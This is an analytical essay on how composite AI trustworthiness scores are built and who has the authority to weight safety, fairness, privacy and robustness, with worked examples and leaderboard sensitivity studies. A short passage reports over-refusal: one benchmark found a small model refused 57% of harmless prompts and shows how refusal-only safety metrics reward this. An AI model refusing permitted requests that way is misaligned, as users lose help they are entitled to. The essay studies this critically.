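# Who Has the Authority to Weight the Dimensions of AI Trustworthiness?

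## What is a composite trustworthiness score, and who makes one?

A composite trustworthiness score is one number, grade or rank that combines an AI system's results on several dimensions. A dimension is an aspect of trustworthiness that an evaluator scores separately, such as safety, fairness, privacy or robustness (how well a system keeps working when conditions change). A composite score can describe a single AI model or the company that built it.

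People combine the scores because separate scores are rarely enough to choose a model. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compared eight language models on eight dimensions. For seven of the models, no other model did better on every dimension. A buyer choosing among those seven has to decide which dimensions matter more, or let somebody else decide.

The word "trustworthiness" is also disputed. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), but he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", as *Keep Trusting* reports. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) explains the reasoning: genuine trust exposes a person to betrayal, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a car to betray its driver. On this view, people can rely on a machine, but only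 persons (or perhaps the institutions behind the machine) can deserve trust. Other philosophers have adapted theories of trust to fit AI. The guidelines strongly affected how people later measured trustworthiness, according to the review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), which covers the debate. In what follows, "trustworthiness" means whatever the evaluators score under that name.

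### From test results to a grade

If a laboratory wanted to publish a grade for Alder, a hypothetical chatbot that answers patients' questions for a hospital, the laboratory would have to make six choices.

It starts with the dimensions, and picks safety, privacy, fairness and robustness.

The next step is to choose indicators, the tests used to score each dimension. For safety, the laboratory counts how often Alder refuses harmful requests, but a chatbot that refused every request would get full marks. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem in *TrustLLM*, a benchmark of 16 language models, by adding a second indicator. According to the project's website, TrustLLM's *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, refusals count in a model's favour when the prompt is an attempt to get round its safeguards, and against it when the prompt is harmless. Llama2-7b,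 a small model from Meta, refused 57% of the harmless prompts, and an evaluator who leaves out the second indicator rewards that behaviour.

The third choice is normalisation, the conversion of results to a common scale. The TrustLLM tasks, for example, yield accuracies, a correlation coefficient, a p-value and a toxicity value for which lower is better. Suppose Alder's answers are 6 percentage points less accurate for patients who write in poor English. To convert this gap to a score, the laboratory decides that no gap scores 100 and a gap of 20 percentage points scores 0, so Alder scores 70 for fairness.

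Then the laboratory sets the weights, which determine how much each dimension counts. It gives safety 40% and the other dimensions 20% each, so a two-point gain on fairness makes up for a one-point loss on safety.

The fifth choice is the aggregation rule, which turns the four scores into one. The commonest is the weighted sum. If *x*ᵢ is the score on dimension *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight, and the weights add up to 1, the composite score is

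*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

| Dimension | Alder's test result | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | refuses 92% of harmful requests | 92 | 40% | 36.8 |
| Privacy | leaks personal data in 15% of attempts | 85 | 20% | 17.0 |
| Fairness | accuracy gap of 6 percentage points | 70 | 20% | 14.0 |
| Robustness | keeps 80% of its accuracy when questions contain typing errors | 80 | 20% | 16.0 |
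| Composite score | | | | 83.8 |

The pass marks, the scores at which the verdict changes, come last. The laboratory awards an A from 90, a B from 80 and a C from 70, so Alder gets a B.

The laboratory could have given Alder a C on the same test results in several ways. It could have set the boundary for a B at 85. It could have replaced the weighted sum with the lowest dimension score, which is 70. Or it could have assigned a fairness score of zero to an accuracy gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20, which would have lowered Alder's fairness score to 40 and its composite score to 77.8.

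That last change is easy to miss because the published weights stay the same. On the original scale, each percentage point of the accuracy gap lowers Alder's fairness score by five points, and so its composite score by one. On the stricter scale, it lowers the composite score by two. The normalisation has doubled the effect of unfairness on the composite score, though the weight for fairness is still 20%. How much a dimension counts therefore depends on both its weight and how it is normalised.

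### Four lists of dimensions

Real evaluators already disagree at the first step. Steinle compared five lists and found no consensus on what belongs on them. Four of the five matter most here. One is in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up, wrote the European list. The other two come from academic benchmarks for language models, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust's *Comprehensive Assessment of Trustworthiness in GPT Models*. The table matches the lists' entries by subject, though some matches are loose because the lists divide the field differently.

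| Subject | NIST | European Commission expert group | TrustLLM | DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | valid and reliable | part of technical robustness and safety | truthfulness | none |
| Safety | safe | technical robustness and safety | safety | toxicity |
| Robustness and security | secure and resilient; part of valid and reliable | technical robustness and safety | robustness; part of safety | three separate kinds of robustness |
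| Privacy | privacy-enhanced | privacy and data governance | privacy | privacy |
| Fairness | fair, with harmful bias managed | diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | fairness | fairness; stereotype and bias |
| Moral behaviour | none | none | machine ethics | machine ethics |
| Transparency | accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | transparency | transparency (no test) | none |
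| Accountability | accountable and transparent | accountability | accountability (no test) | none |
| Human oversight | none | human agency and oversight | none | none |
| Society and environment | none | societal and environmental well-being | none | none |

Every list includes privacy and fairness, but only the European list includes human oversight and the environment. A framework may still discuss a subject where its cell is empty. NIST, for instance, discusses human intervention under safety. But an evaluator who scores only the listed dimensions will not score that subject separately.

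A dimension left off the list has a weight of zero. TrustLLM names eight dimensions but tests only six, because transparency and accountability are hard to benchmark. That reason is understandable, but a company that publishes nothing about how it trained its model loses no points for that in an average of the six. In Alder's case, if transparency became a fifth dimension with 20% of the total weight, the other weights shrank in proportion, and the hospital's supplier were secretive enough to score 20, the composite score would fall from 83.8 to 71.0.

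Splitting a dimension also changes its weight. DecodingTrust has separate entries for robustness against hostile inputs, against inputs unlike the training data, and against misleading examples in the prompt. According to Steinle, the project's public leaderboard ranks models by the plain average of their scores on all eight entries, so robustness makes up three eighths of the total and privacy one eighth. In a plain average of TrustLLM's six tested dimensions, robustness and privacy would each make up a sixth. Even with equal weights, a topic's share of the score depends on how finely the list divides it.

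The rankings of two older models show that the differences can matter. When Steinle took plain averages, OpenAI's GPT-4 came first of 21 models on TrustLLM, with Llama-2-7b around the middle. On the DecodingTrust scores, Llama-2-7b came first of eight and GPT-4 third. The benchmarks also use different tests, so their lists of dimensions cannot explain the whole reversal, but they explain part of it. GPT-4's largest lead over Llama-2-7b on TrustLLM was in truthfulness, at 80.7 against 36.5, and DecodingTrust has no truthfulness dimension.

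Gaps of this kind were common among the benchmarks of the time. Huang and colleagues checked 24 other benchmarks against the six dimensions they tested themselves. Fifteen covered safety, seven covered privacy and four covered truthfulness, but none covered all six. Comparing other benchmarks against one's own list does tend to favour that list. The lists have not converged since. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites both the NIST and the TrustLLM dimensions but regroups them. It separates the safety of a system's behaviour from the security of the system, and places machine ethics mostly under behavioural safety.

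The lists also have different origins. Huang and colleagues searched academic databases for papers from the previous five years, had two researchers screen them, and sorted the themes they found into dimensions. The European expert group published a draft and received more than 500 comments through an open consultation, according to the European Commission. A literature review shows what researchers write about, which may not be what patients at Alder's hospital care about. A consultation gathers views only from the people who reply.

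### Who the evaluators are

Three kinds of evaluator do this work. They differ in what hangs on the result.

Published composite scores most often come from leaderboards and company ratings. A leaderboard ranks models on tests, while a company rating grades the developer, often on evidence such as its published policies. Buyers use the results to choose a model, and developers use them to build their reputations. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of new AI tools. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning. Developers are not required to follow a leaderboard's criteria, but a developer with that much at stake will design its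 models to score well on them.

Standards bodies such as NIST supply dimensions, definitions and a procedure, but mostly don't produce a score. They leave the rest to the organisation that uses them. NIST calls for human judgment in choosing both the metrics and the threshold values, which are the second and sixth of Alder's steps, and holds that measuring a trade-off does not show how to resolve it. Its guidance is meant to inform decisions to commission, buy or deploy a system. The High-Level Expert Group on AI is a European advisory body, but its checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, serves a similar purpose. It covers systems that an organisation develops, deploys, procures or uses. The list is voluntary, and organisations may add or ignore items, as Inside Global Tech (2020) noted when it came out. Two hospitals could therefore use it to assess the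 same chatbot and check different things.

Regulators decide what the law requires, so the results of their evaluations have consequences that a company cannot ignore. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to help show that high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", a label that brings extra duties. Somebody has to choose the indicators and pass marks for both uses, even though neither needs a composite score.

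### Three meanings of "authority"

All of these evaluators are authorities in some sense, and the word covers at least three different things.

Epistemic authority means being a reliable source on a question of fact. If the laboratory that tested Alder did the work well, it has this authority, because it knows how often the chatbot leaks personal data and the hospital has good reason to believe its findings.

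Influence is the power to change what other people do. A leaderboard has influence when buyers consult it and developers train for it, whether or not its tests are good. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. This conclusion is about influence and leaves open whether those people ought to have that power.

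Normative authority is the right to settle a question of value in a way that others have reason to accept or obey. Suppose Alder's hospital serves many recent immigrants and would rather lose one point of safety than two points of fairness. Under the laboratory's weights, those losses are equal. Neither the laboratory's skill at testing nor the fact that other hospitals follow its grade shows that Alder's hospital is mistaken, because the weights are a judgment about what matters.

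People and institutions often have one of the three without the others. A regulator can have a legal right to set a pass mark but know less about the tests than the company it regulates, and a small research team can know a great deal but have no influence. Disputes about trustworthy AI tend not to distinguish the senses, and some of the disagreement may come from people starting with different ones. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting worldviews. In the "technocratic" worldview, trust is a matter of measurement. In the "critical" one it stands against power, and in the "relational" one it rests on agency and a social contract.

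If the hospital is free to ignore a single published grade, the grade is only advice, and the laboratory seems to need no right to give it. That argument gets less convincing as the alternatives disappear, which happens when every supplier trains for the same leaderboard, a public buyer writes the grade into its contracts, or a law attaches duties to a threshold. Patients then live with a trade-off that somebody else has fixed, usually without having heard of it. Asking who has the normative authority to weight the dimensions means asking what, beyond knowledge and influence, could entitle a benchmark team, a standards committee or a regulator to fix that trade-off for people who would have chosen another.

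## In what sense is a weight a value judgment?

A weight sets an exchange rate between dimensions. If a system scored by a weighted sum loses one point on dimension *i*, its composite score falls by *w*ᵢ, the weight of that dimension. A gain of *t* points on dimension *j* would raise the score by *w*ⱼ*t*, so the gain cancels the loss when *w*ⱼ*t* = *w*ᵢ, or

*t* = *w*ᵢ / *w*ⱼ

This is the trade-off ratio: one point on dimension *i* is worth *w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ points on dimension *j*. For Alder, with 40% for safety and 20% for fairness, the ratio is two, and it is the same at every level. A rise in fairness from 20 to 22 makes up for a lost point of safety, and so does a rise from 96 to 98. (Under some other aggregation rules, such as the geometric mean, the ratio depends on the scores.)

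Most people who set weights ask how important each dimension is and give larger numbers to the more important ones. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, argue that this is a mistake if the weights are then used in a weighted sum, because they act there as trade-off ratios, which depend on the units of measurement, while importance does not. In their example, a sustainability index lets €100 million of extra GDP make up for a fall of one percentage point in the share of protected species. If the index switches to GDP per person, the same trade-off in a country of a million people is €100 per person for one percentage point. The weight on GDP has to change a great deal, although nobody has changed their mind about how important the economy is.

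Munda and Nardo recommend asking for the ratios directly. The evaluator describes two systems that differ on only two dimensions, then adjusts one of the scores until the person choosing has no preference between them. With *n* dimensions, *n* − 1 such answers fix all the weights, since the weights must add up to 1. If the managers of Alder's hospital said that one point of safety was worth two points of privacy, two of fairness or two of robustness, their weights would have to be 40% for safety and 20% for each of the others. Answering such questions is much harder than giving marks for importance, and Munda and Nardo suspect that this is why index-builders rarely ask them.

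No test of Alder could show that the managers' answers are correct. A second hospital could accept every figure in the laboratory's report and still give up two points of safety for one of fairness. Testing Alder on more patients would make the scores more precise but would not resolve the hospitals' disagreement, because both already accept the scores.

Using a plain average is still a value judgment, because it counts a point on every dimension the same. Most composite indicators use equal weights, according to the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The *Handbook* notes that equal weights are still weights and can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement. Equal weights are easy to explain and favour nobody's preferred dimension. These may be good reasons to use them, but neither is evidence that a point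 of privacy matters exactly as much as a point of safety.

### How normalisation changes the weights

Suppose a leaderboard ranks language models on safety and fairness, with equal weights. Model A scores 95 on safety and 60 on fairness, and model B scores 90 and 70. B ranks higher, with an average of 80 to A's 77.5.

The leaderboard could instead begin by rescaling each dimension to the range of scores in the field, so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. Statisticians call this min-max normalisation:

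rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The safety scores in the field might run from 88 to 96, and the fairness scores from 20 to 95.

| | Safety | Fairness | Average | Rescaled safety | Rescaled fairness | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 77.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 90 | 70 | 80.0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Now A wins comfortably, on the same test results and the same published weights. Rescaling has divided the differences in safety by 8 and the differences in fairness by 75. In general, if *r*ᵢ is the range of scores on dimension *i*, one original point on dimension *i* is worth

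(*w*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ) / (*w*ⱼ/*r*ⱼ)

original points on dimension *j*. With equal weights that comes to 75/8, or about 9.4 points of fairness for each point of safety. A's five-point lead on safety therefore counts for as much as a 47-point lead on fairness, and B leads on fairness by only ten. To get back to one for one, the leaderboard would have to give safety a weight of about 10% and fairness about 90%.

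The OECD notes that min-max normalisation can increase the effect of indicators whose values lie close together. Normalisation also makes the trade-off ratio depend on which other models are compared. If a third model scores 40 on safety and 50 on fairness, the safety range grows from 8 points to 56, and B moves back ahead of A by 0.78 to 0.76, even though A, B and the published weights have not changed.

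The original scores are no more valid than the rescaled ones. A safety score of 95 might mean that a model refused 95% of a set of harmful prompts, and on a harder set the same models might have scored between 40 and 80. No natural unit makes one point of safety equal to one point of fairness, so whoever picks the scale must either decide how much a point on each counts or leave it to chance.

Weights can also mislead about how much each dimension influences the final ranking. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a university dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. If publications have seven times the variance of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, the squared correlation with the total is 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. A point in any of the three still adds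 the same amount to the total, but staff differ so much more in publications that publications largely determine the ranking. Giving all three the same variance does not fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the figures become 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the others, and a researcher could fairly complain that research hardly counts.

Paruolo and colleagues then examined six real indices, including the UN's Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched each component's actual influence. In most cases, because of correlations in the data, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the influence the developers said they wanted. The same mismatch can occur when ranking AI systems. If all the leading models score between 97 and 99 on safety, a leaderboard can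 give safety 40% of the weight and still rank them almost entirely on the other dimensions.

### Measures that presuppose values

Philosophers of science have studied this problem in other fields, especially in research on well-being. Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. For example, researchers can test the hypothesis that unemployment reduces well-being, but first they have to decide whether well-being is pleasure, life satisfaction or something else. She allows that measures can be mixed in the same way.

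"This training method makes models more trustworthy" fits Alexandrova's definition. Even if a flawless experiment showed that the method raises safety by three points and lowers fairness by five, whether the hypothesis is true would depend on the weights. The researcher doesn't have to choose those weights personally. Alexandrova counts a value judgment as implicit when a scientist simply follows the established procedure of a research programme, as a researcher does when reporting a benchmark's standard average.

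The classic objection comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom Alexandrova discusses at length. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he distinguished appraising from estimating. People appraise something when they endorse an ideal and judge whether the thing meets it. Estimating is only judging how far the thing has the features a given ideal requires, which people can do without endorsing the ideal. On this view, the laboratory can avoid endorsing a weighting by reporting that Alder scores 83.8 if one point of safety is worth two points of any other dimension.

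Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose what comes after the "if". Scientists could adopt the understanding of the community they study, but communities disagree, and any way of settling the disagreement is itself a value judgment. They could repeat the study for every conception of well-being, but there are too many. Or they could leave the values to philosophers or voters and confine themselves to the facts. She thinks the last option fails because value judgments arise throughout the research, and because scientists learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they know how institutions harm orphans.

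Nagel's proposal works better for weights than for well-being. A laboratory can print its weights beside the score, and a website can let readers enter their own. But the score is also conditional on the indicators and scales, which few readers can change. The conditions also tend to be left out. A supplier who advertises a B grade is unlikely to add that the grade assumes safety matters twice as much as privacy.

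Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "courageous" thick because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term, described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". "Fair" and "trustworthy" look like thick words too. Calling a chatbot unfair describes how it treats different people and normally also criticises it.

Some philosophers have used thick concepts to attack Hume's law, the principle that nobody can validly derive an "ought" from an "is". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes Philippa Foot's argument that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. She also claims that to call it rude is to condemn it, so a description seems to entail an evaluation. Philosophers still dispute this argument. Critics answer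 that a parallel argument would force people to condemn every overt sexual display as lewd, though many people see nothing to condemn in such displays.

The case for treating weights as value judgments can hold whether or not Foot is right. Suppose she is, and the six-point accuracy gap between Alder's patients entails, by the meaning of "unfair", that Alder is unfair and so bad in one respect. That still wouldn't settle how much safety the hospital should give up to close the gap. Setting a weight requires a rate of exchange between dimensions, and a thick word like "unfair" implies at most which direction is worse.

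This doesn't make weights arbitrary. Alexandrova cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who points out that scientific theories don't follow logically from observations either, yet observations can be evidence for them. Facts can support value judgments in a similar way. A manager who learns that Alder's mistakes with poor English lead to wrong doses has a reason to put more weight on fairness.

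Many index builders accept that they are making value judgments. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. It would ask biodiversity experts to set the weights for a biodiversity index, but would prefer to ask ordinary voters how to balance economic, social and environmental goals. In *Step 5*, a set of slides for a Joint Research Centre course, Kovacic tells trainees that no weighting scheme suits every case and that a composite indicator is "your own product".

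### Letting the data choose

Some evaluators hope to avoid the judgment by calculating the weights from the scores. The oldest method, principal components analysis, finds the combinations of indicators that capture as much as possible of the variation between candidates. The OECD explains that these weights correct for overlap between correlated indicators and do not measure how important an indicator is. If the indicators are uncorrelated, the method yields no weights at all. The results also depend on technical choices. When the OECD applied methods of this kind to an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, the university indicator got a weight of 16% under one standard way of extracting the factors and 2% under another.

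In a newer example from AI evaluation, *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks for language models on three qualities: how well a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, how much room for improvement it leaves, and how widely the developers of capable models use it. Its weights come from a method called CRITIC, which gives a quality more weight the more its scores vary and the less they correlate with scores on the other qualities. The resulting weights are 32.63% for separating models, 35.74% for room for improvement and 31.63% for use by developers.

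Zhu and colleagues present their automatic weighting as a way to "eliminate subjective bias", but they chose the three qualities themselves. They also scored room for improvement by giving 80% of the weight to a benchmark's present difficulty and 20% to a 30-day projection, reasoning that short-term projections are uncertain. That is sensible, but it is a human judgment. The calculated weights do little harm here because each is close to a third.

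They could do more harm in a score for Alder. Suppose that every hospital chatbot on the market leaks personal data in 15% of attempts. The privacy scores don't vary, so CRITIC gives privacy a weight of zero. This doesn't affect a ranking, because identical scores can't separate the candidates, but it means that a grade ignores a failing all the suppliers share, however much patients care about it.

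If two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets both weights. Statistics can help detect this double counting, but a correlation alone isn't enough to decide how to weight the indicators. In an index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The OECD asks whether an evaluator should therefore reduce their joint weight or give each full weight as a separate aspect, and concludes that the answer also depends on what the indicators mean.

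Alexandrova uses the word "inattention" for a failure to notice that one is making a value judgment. She describes a British Treasury economist who insisted that evaluation simply means cost-benefit analysis. In The Brains Blog's *Is Well-being a Number?* she similarly complains that practitioners of psychometrics, the statistical study of psychological tests, hide value judgments by turning the question of what well-being is into a technical one. Statistical weights for AI systems carry the same risk. A figure such as 35.74% looks like a finding, so readers are less likely to ask who decided that variance should count.

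### Letting each candidate choose

Another method gives every candidate the weights that suit it best. Economists call it the "benefit of the doubt" approach. For each candidate *o*, a computer finds the non-negative weights that solve

maximise Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢₒ, subject to Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every candidate *j*

where *x*ᵢⱼ is candidate *j*'s score on dimension *i*. The constraint stops anybody from scoring above 1 under the chosen weights. A candidate gets a perfect 1 if there is any set of weights under which no rival beats it.

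The method's appeal is political, because no candidate can complain of unfair weights when any others would have given it the same score or a lower one. The method also has a rationale when the candidates are countries. If a government chose to put its effort into schools rather than patents, its strong results in schooling may reflect its priorities, and it seems reasonable to judge the country by those priorities.

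*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) applied the method to AI. Its authors work at Yasu, a company with a dashboard for AI costs, and their index rates how efficiently organisations spend money on language models. Two of its three measures concern the reuse of stored text, and the third concerns the share of work that goes to expensive models. Seven of the 39 organisations got a perfect score, several of them with nearly all their weight on a single measure. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this as a known drawback. They also compare each organisation with random subsets of its peers, but they do this to reduce the effect of outliers.

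The drawback is worse for trustworthiness. Suppose we add a model C, which scores 40 on safety and 95 on fairness, to models A and B from the leaderboard above. All three get a perfect score, A with all the weight on safety, C with all the weight on fairness, and B with equal weights. The scores don't help a hospital decide which to buy, and the developer of the least safe model can advertise full marks. The rationale also doesn't apply. A country's strengths may reflect what its citizens wanted, but a chatbot's strengths reflect only what its developer found easy or profitable, while patients bear the risk.

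An evaluator can prevent such results by limiting the weights, for instance by giving every dimension at least 20%, but someone then has to justify the 20%.

### Fitting the weights to harm

The most promising way to base weights on evidence is to look at what happens when people use the systems. Wong and colleagues describe how this works for ENERGY STAR, an American rating for buildings. A statistical model predicts how much energy a building should use from its attributes, and the rating depends on the ratio of actual to predicted use. The weight of each attribute comes from data on energy use, so nobody has to guess how much it matters.

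Suppose that many hospitals used chatbots like Alder and recorded every resulting harm. Researchers could then estimate *b*ₖᵢ, the number of harms of kind *k* that one extra point on dimension *i* prevents in a year. If *p*ₖ is the seriousness of one such harm, the value of a point on dimension *i* is

*v*ᵢ = *p*₁*b*₁ᵢ + *p*₂*b*₂ᵢ + … + *p*ₘ*b*ₘᵢ

and the trade-off ratio between dimensions *i* and *j* is *v*ᵢ/*v*ⱼ. The *b*s are facts, and hard-won ones. But the formula is another weighted sum, and its weights are the *p*s.

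An extra point of safety might prevent two dosing errors a year, and an extra point of privacy might prevent ten leaks of a patient's record. A point of safety is then worth two points of privacy if a dosing error is as serious as ten leaks, and ten points if it is as serious as fifty. The hospitals' data are the same in both cases. Fairness is even harder to weight, because it concerns who suffers the harms as well as how many there are. Two chatbots could each cause twenty dosing errors a year, with one spreading them evenly and the other causing nearly all of them among recent immigrants. An evaluator who only counts errors would rate the two chatbots as equal. The calculation also omits harms that nobody records, such as a patient's reluctance to confide in a chatbot again.

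The formula also shows where the opposing view is right. If everyone agrees that only one kind of harm matters, the value placed on preventing it cancels out of the ratio, leaving *b*ᵢ/*b*ⱼ, which a study can estimate. A hospital that wants Alder only to cut dosing errors could learn from the data how much robustness is worth compared with accuracy, and a manager who insisted on other weights would be mistaken. With several kinds of harm, the same holds if everyone agrees on how much each matters relative to the others. The choice of purpose is still a value judgment, but nobody disputes it, and the remaining disagreements are about facts.

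Weights within a single dimension can be empirical for a different reason. If the laboratory runs three tests of how often Alder leaks personal data, and all three are noisy measurements of the same rate, it should give the most weight to the most precise test. The OECD describes a statistical method that does this, the unobserved components model, in which an indicator's weight falls as the variance of its error rises. These weights reflect how reliable each test is, not how much privacy matters.

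The method assumes that one underlying quantity explains all the indicators. That may be true of three tests for leaks, but it is much less plausible for safety, privacy and fairness together. Even the three narrow measures of spending in Wong and colleagues' index did not rise and fall together. Their correlations were −0.41, −0.30 and 0.08. Their Cronbach's alpha, a standard check of whether items measure the same thing, was −0.70, where a good result is close to 1.

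How much of the weighting is empirical therefore depends on what the system is for. A clinic that uses a chatbot only for appointment reminders can probably agree on what counts as failure and fit its weights to data on missed appointments. The makers of a leaderboard for general-purpose models can't, because a hospital and a games studio may use the same model but worry about quite different failures.

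## How much do rankings change when the weights change?

An evaluator who can't show that one set of weights is correct can still test how much the ranking depends on them by recomputing it under other reasonable weights, which is called sensitivity analysis. If the same model comes first every time, people with different priorities can all buy it without settling their disagreement. Published tests have found results ranging from no change to a new leader in more than a third of cases.

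### Ten thousand sets of weights

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) is one of the most thorough studies of how weights affect rankings. It examines the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, on which the company Hugging Face ranked 4,576 language models by their average score on six tests. The tests cover following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), science (GPQA), reasoning (BBH and MuSR) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro). They measure capabilities rather than aspects of trustworthiness such as safety or fairness, but averaging works the same way for both.

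Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and recomputed the ranking for each. When every possible set of weights was equally likely, the usual leader lost first place in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once.

The figure depends on how unequal the weights are. Sha and Zhao drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1, and varied α, which controls how tightly the weights cluster. With six tests, each weight has a mean of 1/6 (16.7%) and a standard deviation of √(5/36 ÷ (6α + 1)).

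| α | Standard deviation of a weight | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 5 | 7 percentage points | 19% |
| 1 (every set of weights equally likely) | 14 percentage points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29 percentage points | 63% |

Even in the first row, where most weights lie between about 12% and 21%, the leader changed in nearly one in eight draws. Few people could explain why instruction-following should get 17% of the total rather than 20%.

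The model that usually came first did so because its average was high. It ranked only 441st in mathematics, so a buyer who mainly wanted mathematics would have had 440 better models to choose from.

Part of the problem is that the tests overlap. Scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.96, so they rank the models almost identically and the plain average counts much the same skill twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, fewer than 3% of model pairs switched order (Kendall's tau = 0.946), and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. With only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten.

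Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Leaving out a test is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so their finding is partly that large changes in weight matter more than small ones. Still, it suggests that a committee debating whether privacy should get 15% or 20% may be focusing on the decision that affects the ranking less.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) measured how much duplicate tests alone can change a ranking. Lin and Lin took published scores for 354 model configurations, added copies of some tests with the same scores, and recomputed the ranking. The copies added no information about the models, but under equal weights the models moved by an average of 1.95 places. A rule that gives less weight to tests with similar descriptions cut this to 0.63. The rule can backfire when models report different tests,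 so Lin and Lin also developed a version that calculates the weights separately for each model. Neither version can detect whether two tests with similar descriptions measure the same thing.

### Random voters

Steinle applied random weights to trustworthiness scores to produce an overall score for each model, rather than to check an existing one. His method, preference sampling, computes a weighted sum for every model under each random set of weights. A model's overall score is the share of sets in which its sum is the highest. Users who know which dimensions they care about can shift the random weights towards those dimensions, and the surer they are, the more tightly the weights cluster.

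| Priority | Winner on TrustLLM | Winner on DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4, 44.8% | Llama-2, 56.3% |
| Robustness | GPT-4, 94.0% | GPT-4, 81.2% |
| Privacy | Llama-2, 87.7% | Llama-2, 91.5% |
| Fairness | Open-Assistant, 74.0% | Llama-2, 94.1% |
| Robustness and fairness | GPT-4, 65.6% | Llama-2, 66.7% |

As with plain averages, the two benchmarks pick different winners when the user states no priority. But they agree on GPT-4 for a user who cares most about robustness and on Llama-2 for one who cares most about privacy. Part of what looked like a conflict between the benchmarks was therefore a missing statement of priorities. They still disagree about fairness, perhaps because Open-Assistant, the winner on TrustLLM, isn't in the DecodingTrust data. (A model's share of the votes depends on its rivals, a problem that voting theorists know well.)

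On TrustLLM, 11 of the 21 models were undominated, but only five came first in any draw, even with up to 100 million samples. On DecodingTrust, only four of the seven undominated models ever did. Steinle argues that the undominated models that never came first shouldn't count as trustworthy, since only an exceptionally narrow set of preferences would favour them.

An undominated model can lose under every set of weights, so Steinle's expectation that every such model would eventually win with unlimited samples is too strong. Suppose three models score 100 and 0, 0 and 100, and 45 and 45 on safety and fairness. Neither of the first two dominates the third, yet the third never wins, because under any weights one of the first two scores at least 50. A hospital that couldn't tolerate a complete failure on either dimension would still choose the third model, for sound reasons that no weighted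 sum can express.

The count for TrustLLM also depends on how Steinle built the dimension scores. He used preference sampling twice, first to combine the tests within each dimension and then to combine the dimensions. A model that comes a close second on every test gets almost nothing at the first stage. This seems to have happened to Baidu's model Ernie, which ranked second of 21 on Steinle's plain averages but never came first in the sampling. Ernie averaged 69.3 for safety and 76.1 for privacy. A user who weighted only those two dimensions, and weighted them equally, would rank it first with 72.7, ahead of a version of Llama-2 with 71.2. Open-Assistant ranked 17th on the plain averages but won about 10% of the draws because it had the best fairness score. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalize models that often finish second.

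### Where the winner changes

Steinle's DecodingTrust data can also be used to find the exact weights at which the top-ranked model changes. The three strongest models in the data date from 2023, so they are included here only to illustrate the arithmetic. DecodingTrust has three robustness dimensions and five others.

| | Mean of the three robustness dimensions | Mean of the other five | Plain average of all eight |
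|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 60.7 | 83.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4 | 76.5 | 64.9 | 69.2 |

(Steinle's own "neutral" weights are 13% for each dimension, which add up to 104%, so the last column uses exact eighths.)

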